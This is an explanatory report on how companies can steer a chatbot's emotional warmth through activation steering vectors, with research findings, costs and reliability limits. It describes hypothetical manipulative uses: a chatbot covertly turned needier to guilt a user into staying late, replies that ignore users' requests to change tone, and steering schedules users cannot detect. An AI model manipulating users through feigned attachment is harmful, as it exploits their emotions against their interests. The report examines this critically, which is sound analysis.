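# Emotional steering of chatbots by the companies that deploy them: persuasion, dependence and regulation

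## What is emotional steering, and why does it matter who controls it?

Emotional steering controls how warm, empathetic or needy a chatbot sounds by changing the numbers that its underlying model computes while it writes. The company that runs the chatbot chooses the setting, and the user sees only the resulting tone.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her manager criticised her in front of the whole team. At one setting, the chatbot replies that this is a common workplace problem and suggests how to raise it with the manager. At a higher setting, it first says that this sounds humiliating and asks how she is holding up. At a still higher setting, it tells her that it has been thinking about her all day, that it hates to see her hurt, and that it hopes she will stay and talk. The model and her message are the same in all three cases, and the replies differ only because the company chose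 a different number for the setting.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) built a control of this kind in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The team, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a single model at five settings, from cold and formal at −1 to warm and intensely sociable at +1.

### What the number does

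A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The computation runs through a stack of layers, each of which passes the next a list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of text. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model examined in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) has 80 layers, with 8,192 activations per piece of text in each. Training fixes the parameters, which determine how each layer transforms what it receives, while the activations are new for every message.

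The cheapest way for a company to make a chatbot warmer is to write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's messages ("be kind and supportive"). But it is hard to specify a precise degree of warmth in words, and a user can often override the instructions by asking for a different style. The company can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of warm replies. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, and each new degree of warmth normally requires another round of training.

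The third way is a steering vector: a fixed list of numbers, one for each number in a layer's activations, that the software adds while the model is running. If h stands for the activations at some layer, v for the steering vector and λ for the steering strength, the layer passes on

h + λv

in place of h. At λ = 0 the model behaves as it normally would. A positive λ adds the trait and a negative one removes it. Researchers get v by comparing the model's activations on warm and cold text, or by training it on pairs of such replies. The parameters stay as they were, which is how *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) separates the method from further training. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) gives the practical attraction: graded control of style through a single number, with no retraining.

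The method allows a company to use different settings for different users and to change the setting during a conversation. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) describes a system with an extra component that adjusts the strength of an emotion to the scenario.

### Who can reach it

A "deployer" is any company that uses a model in a product and decides how it behaves there, whether or not the company trained it. Only deployers that run the model themselves can steer it, because the steering software has to access the activations in the middle of the computation. Kirk and colleagues therefore needed an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download, and used Meta's Llama 3.1.

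A developer such as OpenAI or Google can do the same to its own models. A business that rents a closed model usually cannot, because it sends text to the developer's machines and gets text back. It can write a system prompt, and some developers sell fine-tuning, but it cannot access the model's activations. As a result, a two-person start-up with a free model can control its chatbot's emotional tone more finely than a bank that pays for one of the best models.

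Some products let users adjust the chatbot's tone. Since December 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to change its warmth (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*), with a choice of More, Default or Less (OpenAI, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*). This is probably not activation steering. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*, the options likely work as an extension of the written custom instructions that users could already give. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), a survey of 2,002 adults, found that 74.8% of those who use chatbots at least weekly do not typically change the default tone, which leaves the choice to the company.

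### Where warmth turns into manipulation

Companies have always trained their staff to be friendly, and few people object, so explaining what would be wrong with a friendly machine requires more precise terms. The most useful ones come from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google. The paper defines persuasion as influence that a person could still resist, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. It treats deception as a form of manipulation and excludes coercion from persuasion. The examples in the table are invented.

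| Form of influence | How it works | A chatbot urging a user to renew a subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence | Lists the features she used last month, and the price |
| Manipulation | Exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade her decision-making | Brings up her recent divorce just before the renewal question |
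| Deception | Plants a false belief | States that the price doubles tomorrow, when it does not |
| Coercion | Leaves no acceptable alternative, typically through a threat | Threatens to send her private messages to her employer |

The use of emotion does not distinguish the first row from the second. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that good reasoning takes relevant emotional information into account, and fear of an illness can be an excellent reason to see a doctor.

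They also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm lies in the manipulation itself, which partly takes away a person's control over a decision, even if everything turns out well. Outcome harm is the damage that follows, such as lost money or lost sleep. Either can occur without the other. A chatbot might persuade someone to eat better using only good arguments, and that person might still develop an eating disorder. A manipulative message also disrespects the person reading it even if it doesn't persuade them.

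The distinction is useful to anyone who tests models, because manipulative tactics show up in a model's replies before anybody has lost anything. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, accordingly count those tactics separately from changes in what people believe or do. (Their "explicit steering" means written instructions to manipulate, and has nothing to do with activations.)

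Suppose a man has put off a hospital scan for a month because he is frightened. A chatbot might warmly tell him that fear before a scan is normal, explain what will happen and suggest that he ring the clinic in the morning. The warmth helps him listen to good reasons. The reply would work just as well if the company stated its purpose at the top of the screen.

Some weeks later, the woman with the difficult manager starts visiting the chatbot less often in the evenings. The company's software detects the drop and raises the steering strength, and the chatbot writes that it has felt lost without her. She feels guilty and stays until one in the morning. In this case, the company hides its purpose, the chatbot influences her through guilt when it should use reasons, and the company gains from an hour she needed for sleep.

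It is less clear which of those features makes the second case manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) raises an objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence, which is that people call guilt trips and nagging manipulation even though both are easy to notice. One reply in that literature is that only the intent has to be hidden. This fits the late-night case fairly well, because the woman can tell that the messages are influencing her but not that their strength was set to meet a retention target, or that it was raised on Tuesday.

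Harm is also an imperfect test of manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe manipulation along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and find it difficult to build a definition on any of them. Their example of influence that may do good is making organ donor registration the default, which raises the number of donors registered largely because people do not bother to opt out.

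A company is responsible for choosing a chatbot tone that uses people's guilt to influence them, even though every chatbot must have some tone. The company might argue that it had to choose one, much as defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, argue that every choice has to be presented somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the defenders of nudges with the example of a packed subway train, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other. That does not excuse a passenger who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door so that the rival arrives late for the interview.

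Some warm lines, such as "I missed you", make a claim about the chatbot itself, while others, such as "That sounds hard", do not. Kirk and colleagues class the first kind as relationship-seeking behaviour, in which a chatbot invites a social bond by simulating emotion, claiming lived experience, disclosing things about itself or showing personal interest. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that such lines always risk deceiving users, because AI systems have no emotions and cannot form bonds. Even someone who thinks the question of machine feelings is open should give little weight to "I missed you" when the company can make the chatbot say such things more or less often.

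Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic, just as a kind doctor can deliver bad news.

### How many people this touches

Before their experiment, Kirk and colleagues asked 2,028 UK adults about their use of AI. In the past year, 33% had used it for companionship, emotional support or social interaction; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among people who reported any such use, 68% had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a companion app, which is designed for an ongoing personal relationship with a chatbot character.

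Enock and Margetts got similar figures for emotional use in their December 2025 survey, where 31% of weekly chatbot users sought personal or emotional support at least occasionally. But a much higher share of all their respondents, 20.2%, had tried a companion app. Some of the gap must come from the questions, since one was about which products people had used for companionship and the other was about whether they had ever interacted with a companion. Nearly a third of those who had tried a companion app had done so only once or twice.

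Both surveys probably overstate the figures for the UK as a whole, because their respondents came from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. Its members resemble the population in age and gender, but perhaps not in their habits. In Enock and Margetts's survey, 92.7% of respondents had used a chatbot of this kind, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that they cite. A third of UK adults is therefore better read as an upper limit than as a central estimate, though even half that share would be millions of people.

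The numbers are at least as high among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads people to chatbots, whether chatbots affect their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

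Assistants have been getting friendlier. Kirk and colleagues had an AI grader score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale, and the scores rose by about one point a year. The median 2025 model matched their steered model at a strength of 0.28, where positive values make the model warmer.

### What the company stands to gain

A product funded by advertising earns more the longer people use it. A company that charges a flat monthly fee may not want endless conversations, because it pays for the computing behind each reply, but it does want customers to renew. Attachment presumably helps, because someone who feels sad when contact ends has a reason not to cancel. Researchers call this sadness separation distress and use it as a marker of attachment.

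This interest often coincides with the user's, since people return to things that help them. But a user's wish for comfort tonight can conflict with their need for sleep, friends and work. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues count balancing immediate and long-term well-being among the central problems of human relationships with AI. A company that measures minutes of use and subscription renewals sees mostly the immediate benefits. Since the deaths of several young users, chatbots have been accused in court of putting continued engagement ahead of safety.

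This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Carroll and colleagues explain how a system trained to maximise clicks or viewing time can come to exploit people's weaknesses because doing so raises its score, even if its designers didn't plan for that. They add that an incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, and that designers remain responsible either way. Emotional steering makes this easier because its strength is a single number, the kind of setting companies tune by experiment. A product team could give a thousand users a strength of 0.3 and another thousand 0.5, keep whichever brings more people back, and repeat the test every month. Over time, the team could end up with a needy chatbot that nobody had set out to build.

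## How is a model's warmth changed from the inside, and what does it cost?

To build a steering vector for warmth, a company needs a model whose activations it can read. It collects warm and cold replies to the same messages and runs them all through the model. Software records the activations at one chosen layer and averages them separately for the warm and cold replies. The steering vector, v, is the warm average minus the cold average. From then on, the software adds λv, a multiple of v, to that layer's activations for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes.

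A real model has thousands of activations per token at each layer, but a small table can show the arithmetic with three activations and invented numbers.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over warm replies | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Average over cold replies | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| v (warm minus cold) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| h, the activations for a new token | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| h + 0.5v | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

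The second number is the same in both averages, so it cancels out in v, and steering doesn't change it. Anything else the warm and cold replies share, such as language and topic, should also cancel out.

In this toy model, the first and third numbers added together measure warmth. The sum is 2.5 for the average warm reply and 0.5 for the average cold one. The new token starts at 0.5, the cold average, and a steering strength of 0.5 moves it to 1.5, halfway to the warm average. The same setting would move a token already at 1.5 to 2.5, because the formula adds the same amount wherever the token starts.

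Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, propose setting a model's warmth to a chosen level instead of pushing it up or down from its current level. Their software measures where the activations lie on a line from cold to warm, then moves them to a chosen point. Zero then means the midpoint between cold and warm, whereas with pushing it means an unmodified model. Both methods steered about equally well in their tests, so the main advantage of setting the level is that a given number refers to the same point on the line at every token.

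### Where the method came from, and a weakness

*Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) made a vector from just two prompts, "Love" and "Hate", using GPT-2-XL, a small model by today's standards. The unmodified model completed "I hate you because" with an insult. With the vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

Earlier researchers had steered language models with vectors, but they found each vector through training. Turner and colleagues showed that subtraction was enough to find one. They also found that adding the "Love" half alone works less well than adding the difference.

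A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, so later researchers averaged over hundreds of pairs. Dong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Emotion Generation with Emotion Vectors*, used 500 questions, 100 for each of five emotions. Their models answered each question once neutrally and once with the emotion. They used the average difference as the vector and added it at every layer. The results were sometimes a little odd, as when a steered model was asked when a shop closes and, after giving the time, added a second speaker who expressed great relief.

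The method's weakness is that subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets of replies, including unintended ones. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) wrote eight pairs of replies by hand, each with one guarded and one eager reply, to find a single activation that would make a fictional texting partner more distant or more affectionate. Every eager reply contains an exclamation mark and no guarded reply does, so a vector made from those pairs would partly represent punctuation. However, they used the pairs only to choose a candidate activation, which they then tested on new messages.

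### Training the vector

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, found a different problem with averaging. One popular method shows the model a multiple-choice question, appends the letter of an answer and records the activations at that letter. Their example asked whether to claim some buried gold in secret. They appended the greedy answer, added the method's wealth-seeking vector and let Llama 2 continue. The model recommended integrity and honesty, so the activations at the answer's letter were evidently a poor predictor of what it would write next.

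Their alternative, Bidirectional Preference Optimization, starts with a vector of zeros and adjusts it until adding it makes the model more likely to write the replies they want. Kirk and colleagues trained their relationship-seeking vector this way. Three language models generated 5,510 test cases that contrasted a relationship-seeking response with a relationship-avoiding one, and the team kept the 89% that an AI grader rated highly. They then split the longer conversations at each of the chatbot's turns, which gave 16,141 pairs, and used 15,896 of them for training.

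For each pair, call the conversation so far q, the relationship-seeking reply r_T (the target) and the relationship-avoiding reply r_O (the opposite). A(q) stands for the activations at the chosen layer, and π(r | A(q)) for the probability that the rest of the model then produces reply r. Two quantities compare the steered model with the original:

R_T = log [ π(r_T | A(q) + dv) / π(r_T | A(q)) ]

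R_O = log [ π(r_O | A(q) + dv) / π(r_O | A(q)) ]

The training searches for the v that makes the average of the following expression as small as possible:

−log σ( dβ (R_T − R_O) )

R_T is positive if steering makes the sociable reply more likely, and R_O measures the same change for the cold reply. Both divide by the original probability so that a reply that was already likely doesn't count as a success.

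The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 for an input of zero. So the expression starts at 0.69, when v is all zeros, and falls towards zero as the gap between R_T and R_O widens. The constant β, which Kirk and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how wide the gap has to get before widening it further barely lowers the expression. With a smaller β, the vector can move the model further from its original behaviour.

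The remaining symbol, d, is randomly set to +1 or −1 with equal probability. When d is −1, the software subtracts v, and the formula favours the cold reply. This trains one vector to work in both directions, which Kirk and colleagues needed because their experiment compared positive and negative strengths.

Small changes in the probability of each token can greatly reduce the expression. Suppose both replies are 100 tokens long, and the vector makes each token of the warm reply about 10% more likely and each token of the cold reply about 10% less likely. Then R_T is roughly 10 and R_O is roughly −10. Multiplying the gap of 20 by β gives 2, and the expression falls from 0.69 to 0.13.

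The training changes only the numbers in v. The team used eight high-end H200 AI chips to train 32 vectors across two sizes of Llama 3.1 and a range of layers. They then looked for the vector that raised relationship-seeking most steeply while making the replies least incoherent. The vector they chose acts at layer 31 of the 70-billion-parameter model. Middle layers worked best, as they had for Turner and colleagues. Early layers mostly process low-level features of the text, and by the last layers the model is close to its final output.

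### The emotions a model already represents

Warmth and relationship-seeking are traits that researchers chose in advance. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked more widely, extracting vectors for 171 emotions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, from "blissful" to "desperate".

For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories in which a character feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, for a total of 205,200 stories across all emotions. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged the results over all the stories for that emotion.

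"Nostalgic" has no obvious opposite to subtract, so the researchers subtracted the average across all the emotions. This leaves whatever distinguishes nostalgic stories from emotional stories in general.

Finally, the team tried to remove unintended differences from the emotion vectors. They ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and found the directions in which the activations varied most. Strong variation in text without emotion probably reflects something else, such as topic or format, so they removed from every emotion vector the directions that together explained half of this variation. This reduced the noise, although the uncleaned vectors led to the same broad findings.

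The vectors seem to capture more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol, feeling great and wanting more, and only the dose differed between versions of the message. When the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the activations in the later layers moved towards the "terrified" vector. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

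The method also works on other models. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, generated another 205,200 stories, extracted representations of the same 171 emotions from an open-weight model, and reproduced the core results. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* covers two more open-weight models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

### Pleasant and intense are separate settings

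Psychologists often describe emotions by two properties. Valence is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how intense or activated it is. Contentment and excitement are both pleasant, but excitement is much higher in arousal.

The emotion vectors have a similar structure. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the direction in which their 171 vectors differed most correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81 (1 would be a perfect match). The direction with the next-largest differences correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66.

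The valence result is better supported than the arousal result. Hollowell got 0.72 for valence, and *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports 0.76 and 0.83 for its two models. In that paper, arousal reached no more than 0.45, and the figure depended on which model had written the stories. Hollowell matched Anthropic's arousal figure only when using all 171 emotions and the later layers, and so does not count it as replicated. Much of the structure was also present in the fixed numbers the model assigns to each token before any layer runs, so some of it may reflect only which words tend to appear together.

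In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) turned valence and arousal into controls. They made vectors for 27 emotions, asked the model to rate each emotion's name for valence and arousal, and found the directions that best predicted those ratings. Plotted on these two axes, the emotions form a rough circle, similar to a well-known diagram in psychology.

They then steered Llama 3.1-8B along each axis while it continued neutral stories and answered factual questions. Separate software scored the text from 1 to 5. Steering valence changed the text's pleasantness score by about three-quarters of a point in either direction. Steering arousal could raise the intensity score by 0.50 points but lower it by only 0.16. Steering valence strongly in either direction also made the text more intense, as very happy and very unhappy writing tends to be.

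A company that wants a comforting chatbot therefore can't just turn up happiness. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with a positive-sentiment vector, when asked to comfort someone whose dog had died, called the loss "a very special and joyful occasion". "Take your time, I'm here" and "I can't stop thinking about you!" are both affectionate, but only the first is calm. A company could presumably build a vector for either kind of affection.

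### Intensity, and the parts of empathy

EmoVec, the system in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, is designed to control how strongly a model expresses an emotion. For each of eight emotions, it derives a vector by comparing neutral and emotional responses to the same scenario, then adds that vector at the model's last layer. After that layer, the model only converts its activations into word probabilities, so adding the vector has roughly the effect of raising the scores of words that fit the emotion by a fixed amount.

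GPT-4o's ratings of emotional intensity averaged 69.5 out of 100 for unsteered replies from Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Steering at strengths of 5, 10 and 50 raised the average to 72.5, 76.2 and 84.2. Similarity in meaning to the unsteered replies, where 1 means the same meaning, fell to 0.92, 0.89 and 0.80. Stronger steering did not always produce more emotion. In Llama 3.1-8B, the disgust score fell from 61.6 at a strength of 5 to 54.2 at a strength of 10.

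A steering strength means very little without the vector it multiplies. EmoVec's vectors all have a length of 1, those of Kirk and colleagues have whatever length the training gave them, and Anthropic's researchers express strength as a fraction of the typical size of the activations. A strength of 50 in EmoVec is therefore not fifty times the strongest setting that Kirk and colleagues used.

To remove traces of the topic, EmoVec's published formulas subtract the average shift for each emotion before finding that emotion's direction. This is puzzling because the basic method uses that average shift as the emotion's vector. Taken literally, the formulas remove the most obvious signal and derive the direction from what is left. The scores still rise, so either enough signal remains or the formulas do not quite match the software.

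The component that adjusts EmoVec's strength to the scenario also scales it to the size of the current activations. On 500 mental-health questions, this raised Qwen's score for emotional richness from 66.1 to 78.8, level with Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. One user wrote that life had become meaningless and every day was the same. The unsteered model replied that boredom with routine is common and offered suggestions. The steered model first said that this sounded exhausting and that nothing was wrong with the user.

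In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) split empathy into three parts: acknowledging a feeling, showing an understanding of the situation, and asking questions that invite the person to say more. For each part, they took the difference between the model's average activations for 100 peer-support replies that showed it and for 100 that did not.

Of the three vectors, those for understanding and for asking questions pointed partly in opposite directions in all three models examined. Steering Llama 3.1-8B towards asking questions raised its question-asking score from 0.15 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered its score for acknowledging feelings by about 0.23. A company that tuned a chatbot to keep people talking could therefore end up with one that asks many questions but offers less comfort.

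### What it costs the company

A steering vector takes up very little space compared with the model it steers. For the 70-billion-parameter model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a vector for one layer has 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, the vector takes up about 16 kilobytes and the model's parameters take up 140 gigabytes. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) reports that around 50 vectors for a 4-billion-parameter model take up less than 300 kilobytes, which is consistent with this estimate.

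The extra arithmetic is negligible too. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). A model with 70 billion parameters therefore performs roughly 140 billion operations per token. Adding the vector takes 8,192 more, or about one for every 17 million.

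Real servers can slow down by more than this. Xu and colleagues built steering into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and measured its speed on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With many requests running at once, steering a single layer cut the output per second by about 4% for long replies and 10% for short ones. The delay presumably comes from interrupting the model's normal computation to make the additions, since the additions themselves can't explain it. It should matter less for a large model, which takes much longer to produce each token. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports negligible slowdown for simple vectors on models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

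Making a vector by averaging also takes little computation. Eight modern data-centre chips could run 500 replies of 200 tokens each, or 100,000 tokens in total, through a 70-billion-parameter model in well under a minute. Collecting good examples and checking the results would take far longer. Training a vector, as Kirk and colleagues did, takes more computation but still produces only one short list of numbers.

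The table compares the three ways of making a chatbot warmer.

| | System prompt | Fine-tuning | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting it up | Write a few sentences | Collect examples and train the model | Collect examples, then average or train a vector |
| Running it | More text to process | No extra cost | Almost no arithmetic, some software delay |
| Changing the warmth | Immediate, but hard to do in fine steps | Usually another round of training | Immediate, to any value |
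| Adjusting it per user | Easy | Needs a separate version for each setting | Easy: one number per user |
| What the user can see | The tone, and the prompt if it leaks | The tone | The tone |
| What an inspector could find inside the company | Readable instructions | Changed parameters | A list of numbers and a multiplier |

Prompts also require little computation, so saving computation is rarely enough reason to prefer steering. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) estimates how much computation a 100-token steering prompt adds to a 20-token message. The prompt accounts for 84% of the computation used to read the input, roughly its share of the text, but adds only 0.41% to the computation used to write each token of the reply. Fine-tuning also takes less computation than it used to. With a method called LoRA, a company trains a small add-on, leaves the original parameters unchanged,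 and can swap add-ons between users. It would still need to train one for each degree of warmth or find a way to blend them.

The advantage of steering is that it lets a company adjust a model's warmth finely and at any moment. In the software that Xu and colleagues built, each request to the model can specify its own vector and strength, so the warmth can change from one message to the next.

Chawla and Dhiman built a chatbot that played a texting partner who alternated between warm and cold. They did this with one graphics processor and 16 handwritten replies, reversing the direction of steering between messages on a schedule. On a scale from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (keeping the other person at a distance), three AI raters gave the cold replies an average of about 3.3 and the warm ones about 1.5. The study was small, with three scripted conversations run three times each on a 4-billion-parameter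 model. In a separate comparison of single replies, a human reviewer often saw no difference.

A user would find it hard to discover such a schedule. People sometimes get a chatbot to reveal its system prompt, but the model cannot repeat a steering vector, because the vector is not part of any text it reads. Downloading the same open-weight model would not help either, because the published files contain only the original parameters. The vector, its strength and the schedule exist only in the company's software.

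## How reliable is the control, and what else does it change in the model?

Kirk and colleagues planned to give different people different degrees of warmth, so they first checked that each steering strength produced the degree they intended. Their checks are the best evidence that emotional steering can be precise. Other researchers, mostly using smaller models and simpler vectors, have had less success. Several have also found that steering changes more than a model's tone.

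### How closely the tone follows the number

Kirk and colleagues first compared steering to prompting. They generated replies to 245 test items from Llama at a range of steering strengths, and from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with prompts that described equivalent levels of sociability. An AI grader scored every reply for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Each unit of steering strength raised Llama's score by 2.39 points, while the equivalent change in the prompt raised Claude's by 1.83 and GPT-4o's by 0.78. The steered replies were only about 0.2 points less coherent than those of the other two models.

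A steeper slope means steering covers a wider range, which is not quite the same as finer control. The test also compared a steered Llama with two other models, so some of the gap may come from the models rather than the method.

The team's calibration study is better evidence of precision because its ratings came from people. The 297 participants read and held conversations at steering strengths from −1.5 to +1.5, and rated the chatbot on six scales, such as cold to warm and robot-like to human-like. They also ranked replies to the same message from most to least relationship-seeking. Ratings of relationship-seeking rose linearly with steering strength, while ratings of coherence showed no significant trend.

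Another test looked at whether users could undo the setting. Partway through a conversation, a simulated user asked the chatbot to talk like a close friend or to act more like a tool. Scores moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points on the ten-point scale for models whose style was set by a prompt, but by less than 0.25 for the steered model. Llama without steering also changed its style when asked, so the stability came from the vector. However, Kirk and colleagues ran this test at ±1.5, which is stronger than any setting they later used in their experiment, and users might find a milder setting easier to undo.

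The researchers wanted this stability because it kept participants from changing their treatment. In a commercial product, a clingy chatbot may stay clingy even after a user asks it to back off.

*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* also relies on human judges. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters wrote texts at eight steering strengths, from 0 to 0.35, and 190 participants rated how strongly each text expressed six emotions. The table gives the average rating of each emotion, out of 7, in texts steered towards that emotion.

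| Emotion | No steering | Strength of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Readers noticed the change for every emotion except surprise. Joy, the closest of the six to warmth, peaked at 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 and then fell. The texts became harder to understand as the strength rose, and the paper recommends a strength of about 0.15. When the researchers steered towards anger, the disgust score from emotion-classifying software rose more than the anger score.

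### Where the control weakens

A direction in a model's activations can distinguish empathetic text from flat text without giving a company much power to make the model empathetic. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, looked for this gap in three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One of the directions represented emotional resonance, or sharing in the other person's feelings when replying.

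Jisun used software to score resonance from 0 to 2, and compared the effect of steering with the difference between a model's ordinary replies to emotional messages and to neutral ones. In Qwen, that difference was 1.10 points and steering added 0.29, about 26% of it. The equivalent shares were 8% in Llama and 4% in Gemma. Llama's gain appeared at only one of the two layers Jisun tried.

These figures may understate what steering can do, because 40 of the 50 test messages were emotional and the models already answered those with considerable feeling. It is also unclear whether readers would notice the change. Jisun asked six volunteers to compare pairs of replies, but they did little better than chance even on pairs written to differ in warmth, so their judgments of the steered replies are not evidence either way. A second vector, for showing an understanding of someone's situation, changed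 the text but not the scores. The scoring software turned out to be too coarse to detect a small improvement, so Jisun does not treat this as a failure of steering.

Several differences could explain why Kirk and colleagues did so much better. Their model was about eight to ten times larger, and they trained 32 vectors and kept the best, whereas Jisun averaged activations. Relationship-seeking also includes conspicuous behaviour, such as jokes and claims to have feelings, which is probably easier to add to a reply and to score than a subtle form of empathy.

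Even when steering does change the tone, the writing can suffer. Researchers often measure this with perplexity, which is how unpredictable a language model finds a text. If the text has N tokens and p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities that the model assigned to each one before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) )

A perplexity of 18 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely ones.

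In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) steered Llama 3.1-8B towards emotional support and measured perplexity and what they call affect. Without steering, affect was 0.50 and perplexity was 18. At a strength of 2, affect rose to 0.92 and perplexity to 55. At 2.5, affect was only 0.04 higher, but perplexity reached 90. At 4, perplexity was 450 and affect had fallen from its peak. The team therefore chose a strength of 2.

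Both numbers are imperfect measures of what a company would want to know. Affect here is a sentiment classifier's estimate of the probability that a reply is positive, so a cheerful reply to a bereaved person could score well. Higher perplexity is not always bad, because an unusually thoughtful sentence is less predictable than a bland one. When three people rated single replies out of 5, the steered replies averaged 3.53 and the unsteered ones 2.54, although some of the groups compared contained very few replies.

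Some of the worst steered replies repeated an earlier line word for word. Another contained a made-up story about men who had been drinking all day, when the other person was describing plans for the beach. In an exchange about going sledding with roommates, the model replied, "You have grown up into such an amazing person." A fixed vector pushes every reply in the same direction, whether or not that suits the conversation.

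In a comparison by Chebrolu and colleagues, the share of positive replies rose from 0.33 to about 0.78 over several turns, but it rose by the same amount when they never steered the model. This undercuts their argument, also made in the paper, that the effects of steering build up over a conversation.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested far more behaviours, 50 in all, in the same 8-billion-parameter Llama. For personality traits such as agreeableness, steering slightly outperformed prompting, scoring 90.8 out of 100 against 87.9. It was much worse at making the model imitate people such as Marie Curie, presumably because that takes knowledge as well as manner. Steered replies averaged only 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones, and were often off topic. Those averages cover all trials, so they probably include steering strengths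 that no company would choose. As the strength increased, coherence fell steadily, while the trait grew stronger up to a point and then faded.

A steering vector that works on average may still do nothing for some inputs and have the opposite of the intended effect on others, according to evidence reviewed in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025). Braun then examined 36 behaviours in Llama 2 to find out why some are easier to steer.

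The best clue to whether steering would be reliable was whether the pairs of examples used to make the vector gave differences in activations that pointed in roughly the same direction. When they do, their average represents them well and steering tends to be reliable, but if they point in many directions, the average may represent none of them. For instance, comforting someone after a funeral and congratulating someone on a new job are both warm, but a model might represent them quite differently. A company could measure how closely the differences align before releasing a steered chatbot. Bas and Novak found practically no correlation between how well steering worked and the size of the gap between positive and negative examples.

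### Steering did not create a persuader

Emotional steering would be far more worrying if a company could add a persuasion vector as easily as a warmth vector. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this on Qwen2.5-7B. A simulated user expressed doubt about one of 600 claims, ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories, and the researchers counted how often the model argued for the claim without being told to persuade. They did not measure whether these attempts would change anyone's mind.

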